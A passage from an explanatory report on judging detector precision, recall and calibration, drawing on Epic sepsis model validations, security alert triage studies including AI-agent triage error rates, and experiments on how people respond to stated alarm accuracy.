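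Epic and the Michigan researchers measured different things. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated each one from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and left out scores from after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on a definition less useful to hospitals and patients. The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures therefore doesn't measure drift alone.

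According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would reduce false positives and be more appropriate for attending physicians and nurses. But a higher threshold can't raise recall above 33%, and it doesn't change the area under the ROC curve, which covers every threshold.

In a later test on 77,000 Michigan patients, the model's performance depended heavily on when it made its predictions. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a ROC area of 0.87 for predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 for predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests and treatments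 they had ordered.

The choice of time limit had a similar effect in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 emergency visits. Precision was 31.4% if an alert counted as true whenever the patient had sepsis at some point in the stay, and 7.6% if sepsis had to follow within six hours. About half of the alerts counted as true under the looser rule came after the sepsis had begun.

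Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, and hospitals can tune it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. The ROC area ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. The old version ran silently on the same patients and scored 0.65 to 0.84.

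The new version's ROC area held up well elsewhere, but its precision and threshold varied widely. To compare the sites, the researchers set each threshold to give a recall of 60%:

| Health system | Share with sepsis | Threshold (0–100) | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
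| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

If Michigan had borrowed Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and probably far fewer.

Correcting for the base rate would not have been enough to predict precision at a new site. Combining Oregon's recall and false positive rate with MetroHealth's lower base rate would have given an expected precision of about 8%. MetroHealth's actual precision was 20%, because its false positive rate was only a third of Oregon's.

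One possible reason is that hospitals with more sepsis also tend to have sicker patients, and seriously ill patients without sepsis can resemble those who have it. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the old version of the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The base rate and the false positive rate can therefore rise together, which the restatement formula doesn't allow for.

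### Choosing a reporting window

A track record from a short, recent period reflects current conditions but contains few true alerts. Extending it further back adds more alerts, but some may come from conditions that no longer exist.

Suppose a detector is limited to ten alerts a week. For 48 weeks its precision was 30%, but then the company introduced a new remote-access tool, and for the past four weeks precision has been 10%.

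| Window | Alerts | True | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 4 weeks | 40 | 4 | 10% | 4–23% |
| Last 12 weeks | 120 | 28 | 23% | 17–32% |
| Last 52 weeks | 520 | 148 | 28% | 25–32% |

The yearly figure has the narrowest interval but is the most misleading, because that interval excludes the precision the detector has now.

Hospital data show the same effect. In *AI Gone Astray* (2022), Yang, Karstens and colleagues built sepsis models from Epic's published list of inputs and tested them on about 50,000 intensive-care patients treated at one hospital between 2008 and 2019. Their neural network, trained on patients from 2008–10, had a ROC area of 0.73 on other patients from those years. The area was 0.72 for patients from 2011–13, 0.58 for 2014–16 and 0.53 for 2017–19. When the researchers mixed all the years together for training and testing, the area was 0.79, which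 gave no sign of the decline.

A major cause was the hospital's switch to new diagnosis codes in October 2015. The model had learned only the old codes and couldn't use the new ones. A version without diagnosis codes started slightly lower, at 0.72, but fell only to 0.67. These models were imitations that nobody retrained during that period, so the figures don't apply to Epic's own product. They are still a reason to start a reporting window at a known change, such as the switch in codes, instead of on a round date.

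The verdicts in a very recent window may also still change. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their data in 2016 partly because earlier research had found that antivirus verdicts on an app take about a year to settle. They also fixed the malware share at 10%, partly to have enough malware to measure performance each month, but a security team can't increase the number of attacks it receives.

Measuring recall takes a longer window than measuring precision because known attacks are rare, and a longer window is more likely to include an update to the detector. The supercomputing centre's recall of 64%, for example, covers attacks from both before and after the team wrote new rules for cryptocurrency mining.

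After an update, an engineer can rebuild part of the record by running the new version on stored events. Alerts that both versions raise already have verdicts, so analysts need to check only a sample of the alerts unique to the new version. The engineer can also run both versions on live events for a while, as the four health systems did. Any difference in results is then due to the update, because both versions process the same events.

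### Detecting that a record has expired

Planned changes are the easiest to handle. A new version, threshold, log source or labelling rule should start a new record, though the old one can be kept for comparison. Engineers can also monitor the detector's inputs. A check on how often the model recognised a diagnosis code would have exposed the 2015 problem without any verdicts on its output, and a similar check on command lines would show that a detector had stopped receiving a field it needs.

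A change in the share of events that raise an alert is another early sign that a past record may no longer hold. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the old Epic model's alerts as COVID-19 arrived. For nine weeks, between 9% and 10% of patients had an alert each day. Over the next three weeks the share rose to 11%, 15% and 21%. The number of alerts rose later because the hospitals had fewer patients. It was 911 a day in the week the share reached 11%, about the same as before, and 1,363 a day two weeks later. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

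The researchers didn't measure accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many of the extra alerts may have been right. A jump in alerts is a reason to recheck precision, but it doesn't show that precision has fallen.

Alert counts are much less useful when attackers adapt. If the login detector's recall halved, its alerts would drop from 116 to 108 a day. The daily count would normally vary by about 11 even if alerts arrived independently, so nobody would notice the drop at first.

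Verdicts take longer to collect but measure precision directly. In the reporting-window example, the team would expect 12 true alerts out of 40 if precision were still 30%. The chance of four or fewer would be about 0.3%, so a count that low is strong evidence that the old figure no longer applies. After only two weeks, the team would have two true alerts out of 20, which would happen by chance 3.5% of the time. A team that checked every two weeks and reacted to such results would get about one false warning a year. Checking every four weeks and reacting only to four or fewer true alerts would reduce that to about one in 30 years, but if precision did fall, analysts would rely on the wrong figure for longer.

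Alerts can also influence the verdicts used to check them. Doctors who see a sepsis alert may order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the usual research definition of sepsis, so the alert can make it more likely that the patient is counted as having sepsis and the alert as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked for this effect by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new version arrived, and found no significant difference.

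If the number of true alerts falls, planting the same set of attacks every month can help the team work out whether attacks have become rarer or recall has dropped. If the detector starts to miss some of the planted attacks, the detector, its logs or the background activity has changed. Catching them all doesn't rule out a drop in recall, because real attackers may have moved to methods that the set doesn't include. The team therefore also needs to add new attacks modelled on recent intrusions at other organisations.

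## What does a detector's precision say about one particular alert?

If an analyst knows only that the login detector raised an alert, and conditions haven't changed since the detector's record was compiled, the chance that the alert is true is the detector's precision, about 14%. But analysts nearly always know more, because an alert names an account, a machine and a time. Any of these details may have been more common among past true alerts than among past false ones. Precision is the right probability for a single alert only when nothing the analyst knows makes that alert more or less likely to be true than the detector's past alerts were overall.

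### Choosing which past alerts to compare

Suppose the login detector's 116 alerts from one day divide like this:

| Account | Alerts | True | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | 20 | 12 | 60% | 39–78% |
| Other | 96 | 4 | 4% | 2–10% |
| All | 116 | 16 | 14% | 9–21% |

An analyst who applied the overall 14% to every alert would underestimate the chance that an administrator alert is a real attack by a factor of four, and overestimate it for the other alerts by a factor of three. Freitas and Gharib similarly break down results for Microsoft's agent by attack phase, though the phases differ much less.

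The past alerts in a narrower group resemble the new alert more closely, but there are fewer of them. If three of the administrator alerts came at night and two of those were true, the night-time precision would be 67%, with an interval from 21% to 94%. A group that matched the new alert in every detail would usually contain no past alerts.

An alert can also belong to two groups with different precision. Suppose the new alert concerns an administrator account on a backup server, and 60% of past alerts about administrator accounts were true but only 2% of those from backup servers were. If no past alert involved both, the analyst can't tell from the record which figure to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it has no general solution. The analyst has to rely on knowledge of what causes the alerts. For example, if the backup software logs in with an administrator account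 every night, the backup servers are the better comparison.

When one group sits inside another, an engineer can compromise by blending their rates. For example, the engineer could add ten imaginary alerts to the night-time group, six of them true to match the 60% rate for all administrator alerts. Two true alerts out of three real ones would then give an estimate of 8/13, or 62%, and none out of three would give 6/13, or 46%, instead of 0%. The number of imaginary alerts should reflect how much the engineer thinks such groups usually differ, and it matters less as real cases accumulate.

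### Scores for single alerts

Some detectors give each alert its own probability of being true. These probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of alerts scored at 30% are true. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* explains that we can't observe an individual patient's probability, only whether the event happened. The same applies to an alert, so engineers check calibration by comparing scores with outcomes over many alerts. They usually plot the share of alerts that were true at each score.

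Scores can be right on average and still mislead. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) distinguishes "calibration-in-the-large", in which the average score equals the overall rate, from calibration at every score. If a model scored the administrator alerts at 78% and the others at 0.5%, its average score would be 14%, which matches the overall rate. But the true rates for the two groups are 60% and 4%, so the scores are too extreme in both directions. The calibration slope, which compares the spread of the scores with the spread of the true probabilities on a log-odds scale, would be about 0.54, when the ideal is 1.

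Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful, either. A score of 13.8% on every alert would be perfectly calibrated for the login detector, but it wouldn't help an analyst decide which alert to open first.

Checking calibration takes many true alerts. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 tests of a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate, assuming it was perfectly calibrated. Each test had 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the measured risk still ranged from about 0% to 30% across the tests. At a predicted risk of 90%, it ranged from about 60% to 100%. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 200 events and 200 non-events to draw a calibration curve, though Riley and colleagues prefer a calculation tailored to the model. The login detector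 would collect 200 true alerts in about two weeks. The supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied had 11 successful attacks on record, so it would need a record about 18 times as long to reach 200.

When attacks are rare, a detector can have a small calibration error over all events and still be badly overconfident in its alerts. *Toward Autonomous and Efficient Cybersecurity* (2025) reports an "expected calibration error" of 0.01% for its intrusion detector on a benchmark, and up to 7.67% for other models. This measure averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of events. If the login detector scored all 116 alerts at 100%, the gap for those alerts would be 86 points, but they are only 116 sessions in a million, so they would add just 0.01% to the average. To be useful to the analyst reading the alerts, the error has to be calculated among the alerts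 alone.

Training methods often push scores too high. Many engineers balance their training data, for instance with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare class. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a model trained this way learns the wrong base rate and gives rare events probabilities that are too high. None of the 71 empirical studies in that review reported a calibration measure. If a model learned from equal numbers of malicious and benign logins and was otherwise accurate, a session it scored at 99.99% would have only a 17% chance of being malicious at a base rate of 20 in a million. A formula can correct for the base rate, but the review cites simulations in which recalibration did not always repair the scores. Even without rebalancing, scores from one standard type of classifier become more inflated as the rare class gets rarer, according to *A statistical theory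 of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025).

### Severity and stated confidence

A severity label describes how much harm an attack would do if it were real, so a rule can deserve the label "critical" even if nearly all its alerts are false. *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026) looks up a standard severity score for each type of attack and gives the detector's confidence separately. But it derives that confidence from the detector's F1 on each type of attack, which isn't the chance that an alert is true.

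*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) warns that detectors' confidence scores are usually miscalibrated. A language model's stated confidence may be miscalibrated too. In one investigation described by Tsegai and colleagues, an AI agent examined seven successful email logins to one account within three minutes and judged them an attack with a confidence of 0.95. A second agent pointed out that a mail program reconnecting would look the same, and that there had been no failed logins and no logins from outside the network. The alert was benign. This one mistake doesn't prove that the agent's confidence is miscalibrated, since a calibrated 95% is wrong one time in 20. Before treating 0.95 as a probability, a team would need to check it against the verdicts on many alerts with that score.

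### Updating the figure with new evidence

An analyst can adjust the starting probability with a likelihood ratio, in the same way that Bayes' theorem produced precision from the base rate:

odds after = odds before × (share of true alerts with the feature / share of false alerts with the feature)

The type of account is evidence of this kind. Administrator accounts were involved in 12 of the 16 true alerts (75%) and 8 of the 100 false ones (8%), so the likelihood ratio is 9.4. For an alert involving an administrator account, the odds of being true rise from 0.16 to 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. A direct count gives the same result, since 12 of the 20 alerts involving administrator accounts were true.

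Suppose the login also came from an unfamiliar device, as 75% of true alerts and 25% of false ones did. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5, a probability of 82%. This step is valid only if the two features are independent among true alerts and among false alerts. If administrators often set up new machines, unfamiliar devices might appear in 75% of their false alerts, the same share as in their true ones. The ratio for administrators would then be 1, and the probability would stay at 60%.

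Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, call independence between tests a strong assumption, and note that the data needed to avoid it may be unavailable when researchers have evaluated each test separately. Practical systems assume it anyway. For example, *Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer models for combining multiple sources of evidence* (2021), a paper on fraud detection, treats its rules as independent because their joint probability is intractable.

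The assumption is most dangerous when one activity sets off two alerts. Suppose a second detector flags 75% of malicious sessions and 0.075% of benign ones, for a likelihood ratio of 1,000. If both it and the login detector flag a session, multiplying the odds by 1,000 raises the probability that the session is malicious from 14% to 99.4%. But both detectors may react to the same remote-access tool. Suppose the second detector therefore flags 12 of the login detector's 16 true alerts and 60 of its 100 false ones. Then 72 sessions a day have both alerts, and only 12 of them, or 17%, are malicious, which is barely more than the 14% for the login alert alone. The safe way to measure the second alert's value is to count how often past pairs of alerts were true.

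Ignoring the second alert altogether can be a mistake too. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated what repeated reports from one source are worth when each report is right 65% of the time. Starting from even odds, three agreeing reports imply these probabilities:

| Correlation between reports | Worth in independent reports | Probability |
|---|---|---|
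| 0 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 65% |

They also told language models to count each source only once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 followed the instruction almost exactly in all 744 cases. Its answers moved further from the correct probabilities because it had discarded real evidence.

### What an absence of alerts means

Recall alone can't tell an analyst whether an existing alert is true, because detectors with the same recall can have almost any precision. Recall becomes important when no alert has appeared. The likelihood ratio for silence is:

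(1 − recall) / (1 − false positive rate)

The login detector's negative likelihood ratio is 0.2, so when it raises no alert for a session, the chance that the session is malicious falls by a factor of about five, from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 250,000.

Negative predictive value barely reflects this difference. If the login detector's recall fell from 80% to 10%, its negative predictive value would drop only from 99.9996% to 99.9982%. Axelsson called this "the base-rate fallacy in reverse", because attacks are so rare that the value stays near 100% whatever the recall.

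*Flow Cytometric Analyses of Lymphocyte Markers in Immune Oncology*, a guide to validating laboratory tests, recommends comparing negative predictive value with the share of people who don't have the disease. Its example is a blood marker for sepsis that had a negative predictive value of 100% among 100 patients. Only 4% had sepsis, so telling every patient they didn't have it would have been right 96% of the time. The marker's recall was also 100%, but only four patients had sepsis, so the true recall could be 51%.

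The absence of an alert is more informative when the analyst already has a reason for suspicion. If an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that an intruder has used a particular login session, the absence of an alert from the login detector lowers that chance to 8%. If the detector's recall were 10%, the chance would fall only to 28%. Both figures hold only if the measured recall applies to the suspected kind of attack and the detector was receiving its logs at the time.

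### When software closes the alerts

When automated triage closes an alert, the analyst sees no more than if the detector had never fired. The October 2026 study by Tsegai and colleagues tested how reliable such closures are. They replayed four days of recorded activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a working log-search system. An AI agent received one alert at a time, chose its own searches and decided whether to dismiss or escalate. The simplest of the five standard approaches made up to three searches and answered in one pass. Others searched for longer, took a majority vote of three investigations, or reviewed their own answers.

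The simplest approach dismissed the smallest share of attack alerts, the 40.4% mentioned earlier, and the worst dismissed 70.2%. Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected. One reviewing approach corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and the other corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

Agents made many mistakes by treating an empty search as evidence that an alert was benign. An approach called ReAct, which uses each search result to choose the next search, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one returned a record. Across all five approaches, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 937 of those (82%) were benign. That is the same share as among all the alerts, so these dismissals were no more reliable than closing alerts at random.

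AIDA, the researchers' own design, splits the work among several agents. One gathers evidence and commits to a conclusion, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. AIDA dismisses an alert only if it has positive evidence of a harmless cause or has completed a sufficient search. Its miss rate was much lower, at 3.1%, but it sent analysts 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the standard approaches.

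Of the alerts AIDA dismissed, 99.3% were benign. The simplest standard approach reached about 92%, which sounds respectable for a method that dismissed two attack alerts in five. If only one alert in 1,000 came from an attack, the same miss rates would give 99.997% and 99.96%. A better test of a dismissal is how far it lowers the probability for a given alert. Applying the two methods' error rates to the login alerts gives:

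| Alert | Before triage | Dismissed by simplest approach | Dismissed by AIDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator account | 60% | 38% | 4.5% |
| Other account | 4% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

An administrator alert that the simplest approach had dismissed would still be more likely to be true than an average unreviewed alert. These figures assume that the error rates carry over to login alerts and are the same for both kinds of account.

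A detector's overall precision and recall may not carry over to one particular alert. Two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts in the main test and no benign ones. An analyst who knew this could have escalated every alert from those rules and dismissed the rest, with 98% recall and 100% precision, both higher than AIDA's. AIDA's agents had no past verdicts to consult, and on another network harmless traffic would probably trigger the same rules. Still, a rule's own record can be more useful than an elaborate investigation. AIDA also dismissed all three attack alerts from a rule that mostly fired on benign traffic.

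It is also unclear how much the debate between agents helped to catch attacks. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the evidence-gathering agent alone had the same recall as the full system, 92.6%, but adding the other agents raised precision from 91% to 98%. The evidence-gathering agent's instructions included a warning that finding no related events doesn't make an alert benign. This warning may explain much of the improvement over the standard approaches.

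Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found a similar problem in a simulated company network modelled on Google's published infrastructure. A language model closed an alert if it classified the alert as benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.7. It removed 90% of the false positives it received, but also 31–44% of the attacks. Raising the required confidence to 0.9, and blocking closure when the detector's own risk score was 0.9 or more, recovered only about a third of the lost attacks.

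Canale's final pipeline sent high-risk alerts straight to analysts, so 80% of detected attacks reached them regardless of the model's output. The model classified the other 25 attacks and missed none, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 12%. In three new simulations, it missed four. Restricting which alerts software may close is therefore safer than relying on a confidence threshold, at least until someone has checked the software's confidence against outcomes.

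### When an alert is worth investigating

An analyst should investigate when the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

probability that the alert is true × loss averted by investigating > cost of checking

Suppose checking an alert costs $5. One alert has a 4% chance of being true and concerns the payroll server, where stopping an intruder now would prevent a $10,000 loss. The expected benefit of checking it is $400, so it is well worth checking. Another alert has a 60% chance of being true but concerns an isolated test machine that the team will erase that evening. If investigating would prevent only $5 of harm, the expected benefit is $3, which is less than the cost of the check, so the analyst should leave it.

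The loss averted is usually smaller than the total damage an attack could do, because it excludes harm already done, harm that other defences would prevent and harm the analyst would fail to stop. Severity belongs in the estimate of this loss, as long as it reflects the organisation's own systems. The calculation should also account for the other alerts that the analyst could have opened in the five minutes spent checking this one. When there are too many alerts to check, the analyst should start with those that have the highest expected benefit per minute.

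An analyst can also wait before acting on an alert. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them makes the detector useless, and it proposes "waiting-time policies". Waiting can bring more evidence, but it also gives an intruder more time.

Dividing the cost of checking by the loss averted gives the break-even probability. A team can use it to compare policies through net benefit, a measure that Riley and colleagues recommend for medical models. Net benefit counts the true alerts investigated and subtracts a penalty for each false one, equal to the break-even probability divided by one minus itself. For a day of login alerts, the two simplest policies compare as follows:

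| Break-even probability | Investigate all 116 | Investigate only the 20 administrator alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.0 | 11.9 |
| 20% | −9.0 | 10.0 |

If the break-even is 1%, the team should check every alert, including those with a 4% chance of being true. If it is 20%, checking every alert is worse than checking none, but the administrator alerts are still worth checking. A team that relied on the overall precision of 14% would have ignored those too.

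The estimate of the probability only needs to be precise enough to show whether the probability is above or below the break-even. If the break-even is 1%, the intervals for both groups lie entirely above it, so a better estimate wouldn't change the decision. If it is 5%, the administrator alerts are still clearly worth checking, but the interval for alerts on other accounts runs from 2% to 10%, and a few more weeks of verdicts could show whether those are worth opening.

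## How do people act when they are told how accurate a detector is?

Suppose an analyst knows that 14% of the login detector's alerts are true but can't tell which alerts are more likely to be true. The analyst should plan to open every alert if a 14% chance of an intrusion justifies five minutes of checking, and none otherwise. In experiments, many people instead respond to some alerts and ignore others.

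### Acting on the same share of alarms as are true

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) summarises several experiments in which researchers told operators that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The operators acted on roughly that share of its alarms, which psychologists call probability matching. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reported that about 90% of participants did this, while the other 10% treated all alarms alike.

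Matching sounds reasonable but works badly. Take 100 alarms, of which 25 are true, and an operator who can't tell them apart:

| What the operator does | True alarms acted on | True alarms ignored | False alarms acted on | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every alarm | 0 | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| Acts on 25 alarms at random | 6 | 19 | 19 | 62–63 |
| Acts on every alarm | 25 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
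| Checks every alarm first | 25 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The operator who matches makes more mistakes than one who ignores every alarm, and still misses three-quarters of the real events. If precision is p, matching gives the right decision with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never better than the more accurate of acting on every alarm and ignoring every alarm. One of these is still at least as good as matching when misses are worse than false alarms. Every alarm has the same chance of being true, so the expected loss changes linearly with the share of alarms the operator acts on, and is always lowest at 0% or 100%.

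Checking the alerts is better than any of these if the analyst has time. An analyst who applied matching to the login detector's 116 daily alerts would open 16 at random and find about two of the 16 true alerts. Checking all 116 would take nearly ten hours but could find all 16.

### Do individuals really match?

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) looked at individuals as well as averages. In four experiments, 256 students worked in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. An alarm flagged containers of a product that seemed faulty, and participants decided whether to send each one for rework while also doing arithmetic to order supplies. Points earned on both tasks increased their pay. They lost two points for each wrong decision about a container, whether it was a miss or a false alarm.

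Participants first practised on 100 containers with feedback. The researchers then showed them the true numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences. Precision was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group. The alarm had the same recall (80%) and false positive rate (40%) in every group. Only the base rate, the share of containers that were faulty, differed, from about 5% to 82%. Any difference in behaviour between the groups was therefore due to the base rate and the resulting precision.

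In the first experiment, 56 people had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, the group with 10% precision acted on about 16% of alarms on average, and the groups with 70% and 90% acted on almost all of them. Most individuals weren't matching the share of alarms they acted on to the detector's precision, although the averages at the lower levels of precision look as if they were. Of the 56, 35 acted on at least 90% of alarms or ignored at least 90%. In the three groups with a precision of 50% or less, 16 people ignored nearly every alarm, three acted on nearly every one and 16 did some of each.

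An average can therefore suggest a strategy that few people use. If three analysts open every alert and seven open none, the team opens 30%, which would look like matching if precision were 30%. People who acted on some alarms and ignored others tended to act on a larger share than the precision. They acted on 20% of alarms when precision was 10%, and 66% when it was 50%.

It isn't clear why all-or-none behaviour was so much more common here than in the 1995 experiment. Manzey and colleagues cite Bliss's review of earlier experiments, where at most 12% of people behaved this way when they could check alarms, and up to 52% when they couldn't. The long practice with feedback may also have helped some participants work out that treating all alarms alike earned more points.

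### What changes when people can check

The second experiment is closer to analysts' work, because analysts can usually investigate an alert before deciding what to do. In this experiment, another 80 students could open an image that always showed whether the container was faulty. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do the arithmetic.

Participants almost stopped ignoring alarms. Even in the group with 10% precision, nobody ignored nearly all of them, and checking was by far the most common response. Participants in that group made the right decision on 98% of alarms, compared with 82% in the group with 70% precision and 87% in the group with 90%. The groups with higher precision made more mistakes because they more often acted without checking.

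Participants also seemed less willing to risk a miss than a false alarm. Ignoring every alarm at 10% precision would make them wrong as often as acting on every alarm at 90%, and would lose them the same number of points. Yet they checked most alarms at 10% precision and checked much less often at 90%.

Under the experiment's scoring, the group with 10% precision checked too much. Checking an alarm earned an average of 0.4 points more than ignoring it (2 versus 1.6). But people in the first experiment's low-precision groups completed an order worth 1.5 points about every ten seconds, so they could have earned more than one point in the eight seconds a check took. In security, checking this often could be sensible, because a missed attack usually does far more harm than a false alert.

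The last two experiments, with 60 students each, made checking harder. Lengthening each check to about 14 seconds reduced checking only slightly. Adding another task had a bigger effect. With the added task, participants in the 10% precision group ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. Those in the 70% group mostly acted without checking. At 30% and 50%, checking remained the most common response.

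A low precision figure therefore doesn't necessarily make people ignore alarms. Participants mostly ignored them when they couldn't check them or had too much else to do. This is relevant to a SOC whose analysts can investigate alerts but have too many of them. The experimental sessions were short, though, so participants may have been more patient with false alarms than an analyst who has seen them every day for months.

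When no alarm sounded in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, participants checked almost no containers if the negative predictive value was 98%, but about 40% of them if it was 93%. That 40% fell to about 9% when participants also had the additional task. People responded to even a small chance of a miss, as long as they had time. The login detector's negative predictive value is close to 100% whatever its recall, so an analyst who relied on it would see little reason to look for missed attacks.

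### Stating an AI's overall accuracy

Researchers who study AI advice usually tell participants how often a model is right overall. For the first of three experiments in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) recruited 1,994 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant read about 40 speed dates and predicted whether one of the two people would want to meet again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer.

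Some participants got no information about the model's accuracy. The others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. These statements were all true, because the researchers had built four models, one with each accuracy, that made the same predictions on the 40 dates.

People told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than those told 60%, 70% or nothing. The effect was small, with the stated accuracy explaining about 6% of the variation in how often participants switched to the model's answer when they disagreed with it. After 20 dates, each participant saw their own accuracy and the model's, which was 80% for everyone. On the remaining dates, the stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation. Paying some participants ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

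In the second experiment, 757 people read that the model's accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the screen later showed that it had been right on either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates. People who had read the higher figure still followed the model more after seeing 100%, but not detectably more after seeing 55%. But in the third experiment, with 1,042 people, whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90% mattered even when the observed accuracy was 55%. Experience weakened the effect of stated accuracy and made it undetectable in one comparison, so some later papers overstate the result when they describe the effect as cancelled by experience.

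Yin and colleagues also looked for a pattern in how trust changed after the feedback. Their data fitted the idea that people compare the model's observed accuracy with their own and trust the model more if it did better, unless its observed accuracy was far below its stated accuracy. They did this analysis after the experiments, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

Analysts can learn a detector's precision by checking its alerts. If they respond like these participants, a displayed precision figure will influence them less once they have handled hundreds of alerts. It could still matter for a new detector, or for an analyst who rarely finds out what happened to escalated alerts. Analysts seldom see the attacks a detector missed, so they would have little experience to check a stated recall figure against, even if it were badly out of date.

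### Does explaining the percentage help?

People might ignore an accuracy figure because they don't understand it. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this with 281 people who decided whether to approve ten loans. Participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final choice. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also read that the system was 75% accurate, and a third got that figure with a comparison, such as "about as accurate as the five day weather forecast".

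| Information | Participants | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 87 | 54% |
| Recommendation and accuracy | 92 | 55% |
| Recommendation, accuracy and comparison | 102 | 48% |

Neither the figure nor the comparison significantly changed how often people followed the system. The comparison made their decisions less accurate, though the researchers couldn't establish why. Some participants distrusted what the comparison referred to, including one who said they usually found the weather forecast wrong. Others knew nothing about the punctuality of French trains, which was another comparison.

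A second experiment with 248 people, who each saw comparisons from different subjects, confirmed that this kind of explanation wasn't enough to help people rely on the system appropriately. He and colleagues suspect that participants overestimated their own ability. The system was right on seven of the ten loans, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 70%, but the average score was 52%. In a pilot test without advice, 20 people averaged 43%.

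The 75% figure had no detectable effect, which is consistent with the speed-dating results, where people who read that accuracy was 70% behaved much like those who read nothing. The loan experiment was also designed to detect moderate effects, so it could have missed a small one. It is better evidence against using comparisons with trains and weather than against stating accuracy at all.

### True and false statements about the same AI

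If people respond to an accuracy figure, a false one should mislead them. Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, showed online participants pictures of faces, each with an AI's classification of it as real or computer-generated. The AI was right on either 60% or 90% of the pictures. A sentence above each picture gave the AI's accuracy as 60% or 90%, which was true for half of the groups and false for the others. Each group had 50 people.

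| Actual accuracy | Stated accuracy | Agreement with the AI | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 55.8% | 60.4% |
| 60% | 60% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| 60% | 90% (false) | 59.6% | 60.8% |
| 90% | None | 62.8% | 63.2% |
| 90% | 60% (false) | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 65.4% | 65.2% |

When the stated accuracy was 90% instead of 60%, agreement was about four points higher for the weaker AI and three points higher for the stronger one. With only 50 people in each group and wide variation between people, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. They are in the same direction as in the speed-dating study, but the face experiment adds only weak evidence.

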